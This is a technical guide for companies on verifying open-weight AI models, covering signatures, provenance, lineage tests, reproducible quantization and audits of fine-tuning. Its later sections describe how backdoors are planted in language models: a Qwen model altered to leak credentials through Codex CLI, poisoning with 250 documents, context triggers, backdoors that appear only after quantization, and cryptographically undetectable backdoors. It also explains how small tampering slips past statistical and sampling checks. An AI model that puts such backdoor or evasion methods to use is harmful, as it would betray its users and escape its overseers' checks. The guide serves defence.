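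**The signature is valid, but provenance is missing.** This is normal for signed models today. More checks on the signature won't help, so the company should ask the provider about the parent model and training data, citing Article 53 of the EU AI Act where it applies.

The licence text may also be missing. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models with a permissive licence label, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and found the full licence text in only 4.2%. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the text and the copyright notice. If the company ships the model inside its product, the files it received may not be enough to meet that condition. It is easier to ask the provider for the missing text and notice before the launch than after a complaint.

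**Provenance is present but unsigned.** An unsigned record is useful as a list of claims to investigate. Anyone with write access to the repository could have edited it, and even honest entries may be hard to trace. Jewitt's team collected 12,514 different dataset names from model metadata and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. The others often failed to match because the names were incomplete. The company can ask the provider to confirm the important entries in a signed statement that identifies the weights by digest. Until then, the company has good reason to stop if the record declares a parent with a restrictive licence, but a declared Apache licence isn't enough to go ahead.

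### Fallbacks for an unsigned model

When the provider can't or won't sign, the company can still gather some evidence. It should start with the strongest source, the provider itself.

The company asks the provider for a signed copy or a list of digests, sent by a route that doesn't pass through the hub. The provider should take the digests from its own release records. If one of its employees instead downloads the model from the hub and hashes that copy, the digests will match the hub's files even if those files have been altered. The list should cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights.

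A large provider may ignore a small customer's request. Digests on the provider's website or in its source-code repository are a reasonable substitute, as long as the account that controls them is different from the one that published the model.

The company pins the model to an exact commit and records the digest of every file, so that all later steps use the same bytes. Jiang and colleagues list fetching a model by its commit identifier among six protections available on Hugging Face. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which scores security measures from 0 to 3, gives 2 for pinning a version without verifying it and 3 for pinning and verifying it.

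**Independent copies.** The company compares its digests with those of copies that other people obtained by other routes. A copy that a partner downloaded six months ago is especially useful, because nobody who broke into the hub last week could have altered it. Two mirrors that copy from the same hub every night count as one source. If the digests match, either both copies are genuine or someone altered the model before the copies took separate routes. If the digests differ, the company should first check that both copies are of the same release.

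After the company accepts a copy, it signs the folder with its own key, and its servers reject anything without that signature. This protects the model from then on, even though the provider never signed it.

If the evidence is still too weak, the company can keep the model isolated in the experiment environment or refuse it. Isolation limits what malicious code in the files could steal, but it doesn't make the model's output reliable, so lawyers shouldn't use its summaries for real contracts. The company loses little by refusing the model if a comparable signed one exists.

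A quantized copy often lacks any record of its conversion, which calls for further checks.

### What the company's own signature proves

An internal signature proves that nobody has changed the files since the company signed them. If the company records its decisions properly, the signature also shows who accepted the model and on what grounds. It doesn't prove that the provider made the files, or that they were genuine when the company received them.

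Kaggle's signatures have the same limit, but a company that signs an altered model is also vouching for it to its own servers.

If a company signs a model that arrived without a provider signature, an engineer may see "signature valid" a year later and assume that the company had verified the provider's signature. The company can prevent this by signing with one key when it has verified the provider's signature and another when it has accepted a model without one. Production servers can then accept only models signed with the first key, or also accept models signed with the second if they are on a list of approved exceptions.

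The company should also sign a short attestation that spells out what the bare signature leaves open. For the university lab's model, it might look like this:

```
subject    weights.safetensors   sha256 c07e...
source     Hugging Face, commit 5b81...
accepted   3 December 2026, by the head of engineering
provider   no signature; policy confirmed by e-mail
evidence   digests match a partner's copy from May 2026
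allowed    experiments only, until 3 March 2027
```

### Recording the gap as an open risk

According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA tells companies that run open-weight models to record a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature. The guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file they received matches the one the developer published. Microsoft introduced the paper, published in October 2026, in the security blog post *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*.

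The paper justifies this order on the grounds that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". For example, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI ran the altered model, the trigger made the model hand over a project's credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing unusual.

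The same limit applies to the tools released after the guidance. On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and others to measure and reduce risky behaviour in models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a related index tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. A good result is useful, but it isn't a reason to close the entry for a missing signature.

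An entry in the risk register is useful if it names an owner, a review date and the evidence that would close it. For the university lab's model, the owner could be the head of engineering, and a signed release from the lab would close the entry. The company could also ask the lab again for a signed release before each review, since providers are more likely to start signing if customers keep asking.

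A company with many models can use scores to decide which gaps to tackle first. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* scores provenance from 0 for an untracked model, through "stated" and "documented", to 3 for a cryptographically signed one. However, a single score doesn't distinguish a missing signature from a missing history. A model with a valid signature and no known parent would presumably score 3, while an unsigned model with a thorough, accurate history would score 2. Separate scores for integrity and history would show the company whether to ask for a signature or for records of the model's history.

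### What the weights reveal about a model's parent

If the metadata is missing or unsigned, the company can look for evidence of the parent model in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers two approaches. A provider can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, but common changes such as quantization and fine-tuning can make current watermarks for generated content undetectable. The other is a statistical test of whether two models come from independent training runs, which requires no preparation by the provider.

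Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program, compares models in this second way. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* explains that it first compares the two models' configurations. If the architectures are identical, it classifies the models as related without opening the weights. Otherwise, it computes five signals from the weights:

- **Embedding geometry.** A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The kit compares how the embeddings lie in relation to each other, a pattern that is particular to one training run and survives fine-tuning.
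- **Embedding size.** The magnitudes of the embeddings reflect how often each token appeared in the training data.
- **Normalization layers.** These small layers keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, and fine-tuning changes them very little.
- **Energy across layers.** The kit compares how the overall strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- **Individual weights.** The kit compares weights directly in a sample of matching layers. Between independently trained models, the correlation is close to zero.

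The kit combines the signals it can compute into a score between 0 and 1. Tokenizers don't count towards the score because unrelated models often share one. For example, StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common.

The shortcut at the start is questionable because, as the same article explains, models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. A company that gets a "related" result from the configurations alone should therefore also check the weight signals.

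Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. It classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, including every fine-tuned and quantized model. Judging by the published percentages, it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Help Net Security attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialist field. Such changes explain the missed pairs better than the false match.

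The kit can also scan a model against about 150 known base models. At the test's rate of one false match in 56, a model unrelated to all of them would produce two or three false matches. The real number is probably lower, because the test deliberately included difficult pairs. Still, a match from a scan is only a reason to investigate further. A scan without a match is even weaker evidence, because the database covers only a tiny fraction of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

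Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, applied the kit to models whose history was already public. NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, some on Meta's Llama, and some on its own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the 15 most similar models in a catalog of 184 and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. The average shares followed the documented history:

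| Documented base of the Nemotron model | Share of Qwen models among the 15 nearest |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% |
| Llama | 0.0% |

A Nemotron model built on Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest. Chance would give about two, since Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalog. A separate method from the company VAIL compares how models respond to fixed inputs, and it produced the same order in a larger catalog.

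This is good evidence that traces of a parent model survive further training and a change of publisher, but the difference is too small to identify one model's parent by counting its neighbours. Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL treat similarity as a signal, not proof, because models can also resemble each other through shared data, tokenizers or teacher models. Before they call one model the parent of another, they require official documentation, verification of the checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis.

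For the example model, the company could compare version 1.1 with its declared parent, example-base 0.9. A high similarity score would support the provider's claim, and a low one would contradict it unless the provider had drastically reshaped the model. If a scan pointed to a different parent whose licence forbids commercial use, the company could ask the provider about that parent.

None of this can replace a missing signature. The kit has to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so it will also recognise one that an attacker has fine-tuned. Help Net Security describes BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning can change far more than that, yet the kit matched every fine-tuned model in Cisco's test. A high score would correctly show that an altered copy descends from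 the original, but the company would still be loading the attacker's weights.

### A decision table

A model can fall into several rows at once, in which case the strictest response applies.

| Case | First response | If that doesn't settle it | Production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider never signs | Confirm this with the provider; get digests by a second channel | Pin the version, compare independent copies, sign internally, record an open risk | Only as an approved exception |
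| Provider signs, but this copy has no signature | Fetch the official signature and check the files | Discard the copy and download from the official source | Not until a copy passes |
| Signature covers only some files | Remove unlisted files that the model doesn't need | Review or replace the others; ask for a complete signature | Only if the company has reviewed and internally signed the rest |
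| Verification fails | Stop; check the signer and version; download again | Contact the provider and keep the failed copy | No |
| Signature valid, provenance absent | Ask the provider for the parent, data and licence text | Run a lineage test; record what is still unknown | Once the licence is clear and a lawyer accepts the gaps |
| Provenance present, but unsigned | Compare it with the parent's licence and other outside sources | Ask for a signed statement that includes the digests | Only if the files pass their own check and the provider confirms the key entries |

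## Checking quantized, converted and fine-tuned versions

The signed model may be too big for the company's servers. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, and quantizing it to four to five bits per weight reduces that to about 4 GB. Hubs offer many quantized copies of popular models, but the company can't check a third party's copy against the provider's signature.

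### Why the signature stops applying

The signature covers only the files in the manifest. Quantizing the example model replaces its two weight files with one new file, which the manifest doesn't list. Converting the model to another format has the same effect even if every number stays the same, because the new format stores the numbers as different bytes. A merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models, has no valid signature even if every parent had one. Fine-tuning is meant to change the weights, so the original signature doesn't cover the new weights either.

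Adapters are a partial exception. Some fine-tuners leave the original weights unchanged and publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights to load alongside them. The provider's signature still covers the original files, and the fine-tuner can sign the adapter. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the adapter and the original model also need a cryptographic link. Without one, someone could load a genuine adapter for version 1.0 onto version 1.1, and both signatures would still be valid. The company can make the link itself by testing the pair together and then signing both in one folder.

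The converter should sign the new file, as CoSAI asks of everyone who alters a model. The signature identifies the converter but doesn't prove that the new file was made from the signed original, because comparing the two files' digests can't establish that. Spoczynski and Melara list outside conversion services as untrusted components. Even honest converters make mistakes, and Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 quantized files that found defective official builds.

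The most direct way to connect a copy to its original is re-derivation, which means repeating the conversion and comparing the bytes. Software developers already do this with ordinary programs. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical in Debian's rebuild tests. In a preprint, Liu and Tsai examine how often quantized models can be reproduced byte for byte.

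### What determines the bytes of a quantized file

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers and small servers. The program llama.cpp produces these files from four main inputs:

- **Weights.** The model at full precision, which for GGUF usually means 16 bits per weight.
- **Recipe.** The number format for each tensor, or array of weights. A "4-bit" file often keeps some tensors at higher precision.
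- **Calibration data.** Measurements of which weights matter most, which the converter gets by running the model on sample text. These are optional.
- **Environment.** The version of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it, the type of processor, and the settings for arithmetic.

The file also contains the tokenizer, the chat template and other metadata.

In the most popular formats, the quantizer divides the weights into small blocks. It stores one scale per block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives the approximate weight, so with a scale of 0.02, code 7 stands for 0.14. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error, using calibration data to make errors in important weights count more.

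The environment matters because it can affect rounding. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round once at the end, or round the product first and then the sum. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.00880 the first way and 0.0100 the second. The compiler's floating-point contraction setting determines whether it may combine the two operations and round only once. Real quantizers keep many more digits, but a tiny difference can still make the search choose a different scale, which may change the codes.

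Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Each machine produced the same file every time, but with default settings the two machines' files differed for three of the four formats tested. Turning off floating-point contraction made all four match. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for repeatable quantization, had already reported the problem and the fix. The fix raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers had not adopted the fix.

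### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai listed the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai read the model card and one file's header in each repository. To pass, a repository had to make the source weights and any calibration data available, and record the quantizer's version and build environment.

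None of the 198 passed, largely because GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor and publishers rarely supply that information elsewhere. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp version, 18 of them from two publishers who use a standard template. One card listed some of the build settings.

For 148 repositories, the source weights and any calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of version and environment was missing. That number is an upper limit because Liu and Tsai counted a repository if the base model named in its metadata had public weights. If the repository contains a fine-tuned model, the public weights are those of its parent, and quantizing them would produce a different model. Only 111 repositories meet a stricter rule that requires the full-precision file in the repository itself.

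The census measures how well publishers document their files, not whether anyone can reproduce them. Without a documented environment, a checker can still try likely ones and see whether any produces the right bytes. For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai didn't establish that the environment affects the result.

### Repeating eight conversions

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to the same publisher, bartowski, and contain models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each repository offered a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, the full-precision weights and the calibration file, and each model card named the llama.cpp version.

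| What Liu and Tsai used | Files reproduced on x86 | Files reproduced on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The quantization recipe made the biggest difference. The model cards named only a standard preset, but the publisher had changed the precision of many tensors. In the smallest model's 4-bit file, 75 of 335 tensors failed to match until Liu and Tsai used the publisher's precision settings. Those settings are in the finished file's header, so a company can read them there even if the card leaves them out.

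The compiler setting mattered only on Arm. The default x86 build of the llama.cpp versions that produced most of these files already leaves the operations separate. Two of the 8-bit files still failed on Arm because one tensor in each stored blocks of zeros with different codes, which decode to the same numbers but change the file's bytes.

Liu and Tsai could not fully reproduce one 4-bit file in any of the six environments they tried. The best environment matched 170 of 339 tensors. The publisher had made the file with an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it.

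They also tried to recreate one calibration file from the text the publisher had used. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new calibration file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just name the sample text.

Repeating this trial leaves two gaps for an integrator to close. Liu and Tsai compared the tensors rather than whole files, because the quantizer can write local file paths into the metadata. An integrator who does the same has to check the tokenizer and chat template separately, because an attacker could alter those without touching the weights. The trial also started from the publisher's own full-precision GGUF files, which the model's provider hadn't signed. To connect the copy to the provider's signature, the integrator also has to repeat the conversion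 that produced those files. Liu and Tsai did this for one other repository and got identical bytes.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a preprint and a very small sample. Liu and Tsai describe the repositories as best cases whose publisher discloses more than most. Two files of IBM's Granite 4.2 model were also reproduced correctly on x86, but the same publisher had made them. The trial covers only quantization with llama.cpp on CPUs. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that run on GPUs, may not be exactly repeatable.

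### Why a close match is weaker evidence

If the rebuilt file doesn't match exactly, the company may be tempted to accept a small difference. Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide in such a difference. They expressed each weight change as a fraction of the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the weights in its tensor.

Two honest builds of a 4-bit model differed in 0.22% of their weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one step typically moved its weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. A test that counts changes larger than 0.1 standard deviations can therefore detect random tampering if it changes enough weights. But across the environments compared, honest builds also differed by that much in up to 0.19% of their weights. If the alarm threshold is set just above that level, an attacker could make almost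 2 million one-step changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without triggering the alarm.

A targeted attack needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai edited the weights that represent a single word to make the model favour it, and kept every change small. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change, though an exact comparison would always have done so. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

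Sharif's draft allows a fixed error per layer for quantized models, which has the same weakness because an attacker can stay within the allowance. The lineage tests from the previous section are even less precise. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes one of these tests, recommends human review because the evidence is statistical.

### Checking a random sample

A company could save work by re-deriving only part of the file. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of the file's 1,000 equal units. A random check has a 0.99 probability of missing them, so the probability that 300 such checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The company therefore has about a 95% chance of checking at least one altered unit.

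This calculation allows the same unit to come up twice. If the company checks k different units out of N, and m of the N have changed, the chance of finding at least one is

```
1 - C(N - m, k) / C(N, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 300 different units, this gives 97%. The table shows how quickly the method weakens when the attacker changes less.

| Altered units out of 1,000 | Chance that 300 different checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
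|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 10 | 97% | 258 |
| 1 | 30% | 950 |

Real files have far more blocks. Liu and Tsai estimate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the company would need at least 260,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker who changes the weights for a single word, as in Liu and Tsai's experiment, needs to alter very few blocks.

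Sampling also saves less than it seems to. The company can rely on a rebuilt block only if it knows that the source weights are the signed ones. An ordinary digest covers a whole file, so the company has to download all 14 GB to check it, and at that point it may as well re-derive everything. The company also still has to repeat the conversion exactly, because a different build could produce a different block even if nobody had tampered with it.

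### Four ways to get a smaller model

The company should first check whether the provider publishes a signed quantized version. If it doesn't, the safest choice is to run the signed original, on larger hardware if necessary.

The second choice is to quantize the model in-house:

1. Verify the provider's signature on the original.
2. Convert and quantize it with a fixed version of the software, with contraction turned off, and record every setting.
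3. Rerun the benchmark and the tests on sample contracts, because quantization can make a model worse.
4. Sign the result with the company's own key, along with a statement that gives the original's digest.

Quantizing the model itself takes a company about as much work as re-deriving someone else's copy, but the company doesn't have to trust an outside converter. It can do without calibration data or use its own sample text. This is probably the best option for most integrators when the original is too big.

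The third choice is to demand a signed record of inputs from the converter. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything that went into the file. An invented example might look like this:

```
converter     quants@converter.example, issuer Google
original      version 1.1 from the provider   digest 5c18...
source file   full-precision GGUF             digest 77e0...
recipe        number format of every tensor   digest a4f3...
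calibration   the file itself                 digest 0d92...
environment   llama.cpp b10603, gcc, x86-64, contraction off
metadata      tokenizer and chat template     digest 38bc...
result        4-bit GGUF                      digest e30b...
```

With this record, anyone who can obtain the inputs can repeat the conversion. Independent rebuilders could publish signed results in a transparency log, and a small company could rely on those instead of repeating the conversion itself. This makes sense when a company needs a particular published file, perhaps because its customers have already tested it. Where the conversion can't be repeated exactly, secure hardware could sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

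Few converters are likely to have such a record ready. None of the signing and attestation formats that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the environment, though SLSA's format has general fields that could hold both. Even a complete record shows only that the converter followed the stated steps. It can't rule out a harmful choice of calibration data, or source weights whose harmful behavior appears only after quantization, like those in *Mind the Gap* by Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025).

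The last option is to trust the converter as well as the provider. Anyone who runs a downloaded quantized copy without re-deriving it does this by default. If the company does it deliberately, it should list the converter's exact account or key, label it as a converter's, limit it to named models, and never accept it in place of the provider's. The company then relies on the converter's honesty, competence and account security. That may be acceptable for the experiment environment. For a product that handles clients' contracts, the company gains little from trusting the converter, since it could make the file itself.

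### Why exact repetition rarely works for fine-tuning

A company usually can't check a fine-tuned model by repeating the training. Few fine-tuners publish all their data and settings. Rounding also changes the results, because training adds up long lists of numbers and the order of the additions affects the last digits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that different processors add in different orders. Machine-learning software often has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only on the same kind of machine. Each training step builds on the one before, so an honest repeat on other hardware produces slightly different weights and a completely different digest.

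Donaghy and colleagues, who work for the company Gensyn, show that training can be repeated exactly. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every operation, and published the training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run. However, the training ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised standard software. *Verde* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software, reports an overhead of only about 60% for a model of similar size. The later test used newer GPUs and a heavily optimised baseline, which may explain much of the difference.

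Repeating the training is more practical when the company commissions the fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an arrangement that would suit a company paying a contractor to train a model on its contracts. The contractor records the digest of the parent model's weights, logs every training step and saves regular checkpoints. It seals these records cryptographically before it learns which steps the company will check. The company restarts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the chosen steps and compares the results bit for bit.

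Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and found no differences. In another test, they planted three faults in a 100-step run and checked ten steps at random. The check took 145 seconds and stopped at the first fault it found, while the training took 363 seconds.

The method slows training even if nobody ever runs an audit. For a 7-billion-weight model, repeatable training took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. To run an audit, the company also needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the contractor, and access to the training data. The odds of catching a fault are the same as for sampling a quantized file. If 5 of 200 steps are faulty, ten random picks have only a 23% chance of including one. Xia and colleagues improved the odds for some faults by concentrating on steps with unusual readings, but for skipped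 steps this often made the audit less efficient. A passed audit therefore covers only the steps that the company repeated. The method can help with a model that is already on a hub only if its maker kept such records from the start.

The preprint *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that a model came from a stated public parent under a declared training procedure, without the fine-tuner having to reveal its data to the company. It claims that this is feasible today, but Xia and colleagues note that generating such proofs adds overhead.

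### Chained signatures

For most fine-tuned models, the company has to settle for signed statements about how each version came from the last. If each statement gives the parent's digest, the statements form a chain. The running example might have this one, where each digest stands for a whole model:

```
example-base 0.9   digest b7d4...
    |   signer: base provider
    |
    |-- "5c18... is b7d4... after fine-tuning"
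    |   signer: provider
    v
version 1.1        digest 5c18...
    |
    |-- "e30b... is 5c18... after quantization"
    |   signer: converter
    v
4-bit copy         digest e30b...
```

The company starts with its own copy of the model and works back through the chain. It hashes the copy, finds the signed statement about that digest, and checks that the signer is a converter it accepts. It then takes the parent model's digest from the statement and looks for the provider's signature on that digest. It repeats this until it reaches a model with no parent. If someone merged several models, the statement has to name all of them, and the company has to trace each one.

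A chain often breaks because an earlier model has no signed statement. The company could then accept the links it has verified and treat everything before the gap as an unsigned claim about the model's history.

A chain is also useful after deployment. If the base provider discovers a flaw in example-base 0.9, the company can search its records for that version's digest and find every model whose records list it as an ancestor. Separate signatures also show who was responsible for each step. Spoczynski and Melara warn that it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a problem when a model has only one signature.

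A valid chain of signatures doesn't prove that the fine-tuner used the parent model it named. Anyone can get the digest of a public model, so a fine-tuner could start from a model whose licence forbids commercial use and name a permissively licensed one instead, and all the signatures would still be valid. The fine-tuner's statement could also be true but incomplete, for example if it doesn't mention a second model that was merged in or training data that plants a backdoor.

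The company can check that a quantized file came from the stated model by repeating the quantization and comparing the results, if the converter recorded enough detail to do so. For fine-tuning, it usually has to rely on the fine-tuner's own account, perhaps with some support from a lineage test. If the company wouldn't trust the fine-tuner to alter a model, it shouldn't accept the fine-tuned version just because it trusts the base model's provider.

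## What must still be trusted after every check passes

Suppose the provider has corrected the benchmark score, settled the licence question and re-signed version 1.1. The company has checked every file against the manifest, confirmed the account and issuer, and quantized the weights on its own machines. It knows that the provider released the original files and vouches for one account of how it made them. Before the model handles law firms' contracts, the company must still assume five things that a signature can't show.

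| Assumption | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is honest | Outsiders have tested its earlier claims and found them true | A signed claim turns out to be false, or the provider won't discuss its data |
| Nobody compromised the training data or pipeline | Records of data sources and staff access; training steps that someone else has repeated | A break-in at the provider, or odd behaviour in tests |
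| Nobody altered the weights before signing | A digest signed at the end of training matches the released files | The digests differ and the provider can't explain why |
| The verification software works | It rejects models that the company has damaged on purpose | A published flaw affects the installed version |
| The loading code is safe | The files contain only numbers and settings, and the loader is up to date | The model needs its own Python code, or contacts the internet while loading |

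The company can test its verification software and loading code directly, because both run on its own machines. The Sigstore flaw disclosed in December 2026 showed that verification software can fail, but the company can update the software and repeat the check the same day.

The other three assumptions are about events inside another organisation, perhaps a year earlier, that outsiders rarely see much of. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted by Help Net Security, found that most of the Chinese open-weight models it considered come with no published training data and no guarantees about the training pipeline. It adds that models from other countries have security limitations too. The company using the model has to rely on what the provider says and whatever it can learn from the weights.

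### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

An honest provider can still release a model with a backdoor. Large models learn from text collected on the public web, where almost anyone can publish, and no provider can read all of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not.

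The largest models in this study trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the attack, even though the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much more. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally.

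The 250-document figure does not necessarily apply to every backdoor or every model. The pretraining backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal. A different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. A model with 70 billion weights is also well outside the range tested. Still, the trend gives no reason to expect size alone to protect a model.

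Someone who can change a model's weights directly can plant a backdoor for very little money. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the final version of the altered Qwen model that stole credentials through Codex CLI took about two and a half hours and $8 of computing time, and the whole project cost less than $50. The model stole credentials in all 50 tests with the trigger and handled all 50 clean requests correctly. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights obeyed the trigger in 75% to 98% of tests after the lightest poisoning, and its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99% or higher.

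ProjectDiscovery sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but these figures are plausible. Checking the provider's signature would expose a copy that an outsider had altered in this way, but not one that an insider had altered before signing.

A trigger can be the kind of input a model receives, not just a particular phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair faulty code correctly in normal projects. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, they still repair it but also insert one extra line, which was harmless in this demonstration. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there is no suspicious word to search for. A model that summarises contracts might similarly be triggered by one law firm's house style.

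Other backdoors appear only after quantization. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once someone converts them to GGUF. If a provider released such weights, the signature would be valid, the original would pass its tests, and the company would create the harmful version itself. Liu and Tsai point out that re-derivation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because honestly repeating the conversion produces the same bytes. The company therefore has to test the quantized file that its servers will load.

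### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) goes further than these demonstrations by proving that, for some models, even a very good inspection would not find every backdoor.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the trainer has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the loan amount.

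Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. Black-box undetectability applies when the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even if the inspector can read every weight. They give a construction for each.

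| | Backdoor built from digital signatures | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| What the trainer changes | Adds a signature check to the network | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What an inspector can't do | Find any input on which the altered and original models differ | Tell the altered model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data |
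| What the proof assumes | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard to solve |
| What one triggered input gives away | Not enough to make another | Enough to trigger the backdoor on any input |
| Effect of further training | The backdoor can survive it | Unknown |

The signature construction uses the same mathematics that protects the model's files. The altered network checks whether each input contains a valid signature. Ordinary inputs practically never do, so the network answers as usual. Someone with the private key can work a valid signature into an input, and the network then gives the attacker's chosen answer. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the checking mechanism, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

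In the construction based on random numbers, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, which follow a hidden pattern. They look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who can't solve the lattice problem. Adding the hidden pattern, which is the key, to an input flips every feature in the network and reverses the answer. The paper also describes a version, based on a different hard problem, for another type of one-layer network.

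Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems support the narrower claim that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, and many others may be easy to find. The guarantees would fail if the assumptions about hard problems turned out to be false, but so would much of today's cryptography.

The white-box result doesn't carry over to today's language models. It covers networks in which the first layer keeps its initial random weights and training adjusts only the output layer, whereas training a language model changes all of its many layers. The paper leaves open whether a pattern planted in the initial random numbers could survive that training, and whether a backdoor can be both hidden from someone who reads the weights and impossible for others to imitate. The signature construction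 is more general and might be adapted to a language model, but its guarantee against inspection of the weights is weaker. A proof that such backdoors can exist is not evidence that any released model contains one.

For the company, the result is mainly a reason to distrust anyone who sells a scanner that supposedly catches every backdoor.

### Code that runs when the model loads

Attacks on the loading software are easier to deal with. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compares eight ways of storing a model and rates only one, safetensors, as safe. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved model. Some of those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can make the file run commands on the machine that opens it, before the model processes any input. Several other formats,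 including the one that PyTorch's standard save function produces, build on pickle and have the same weakness.

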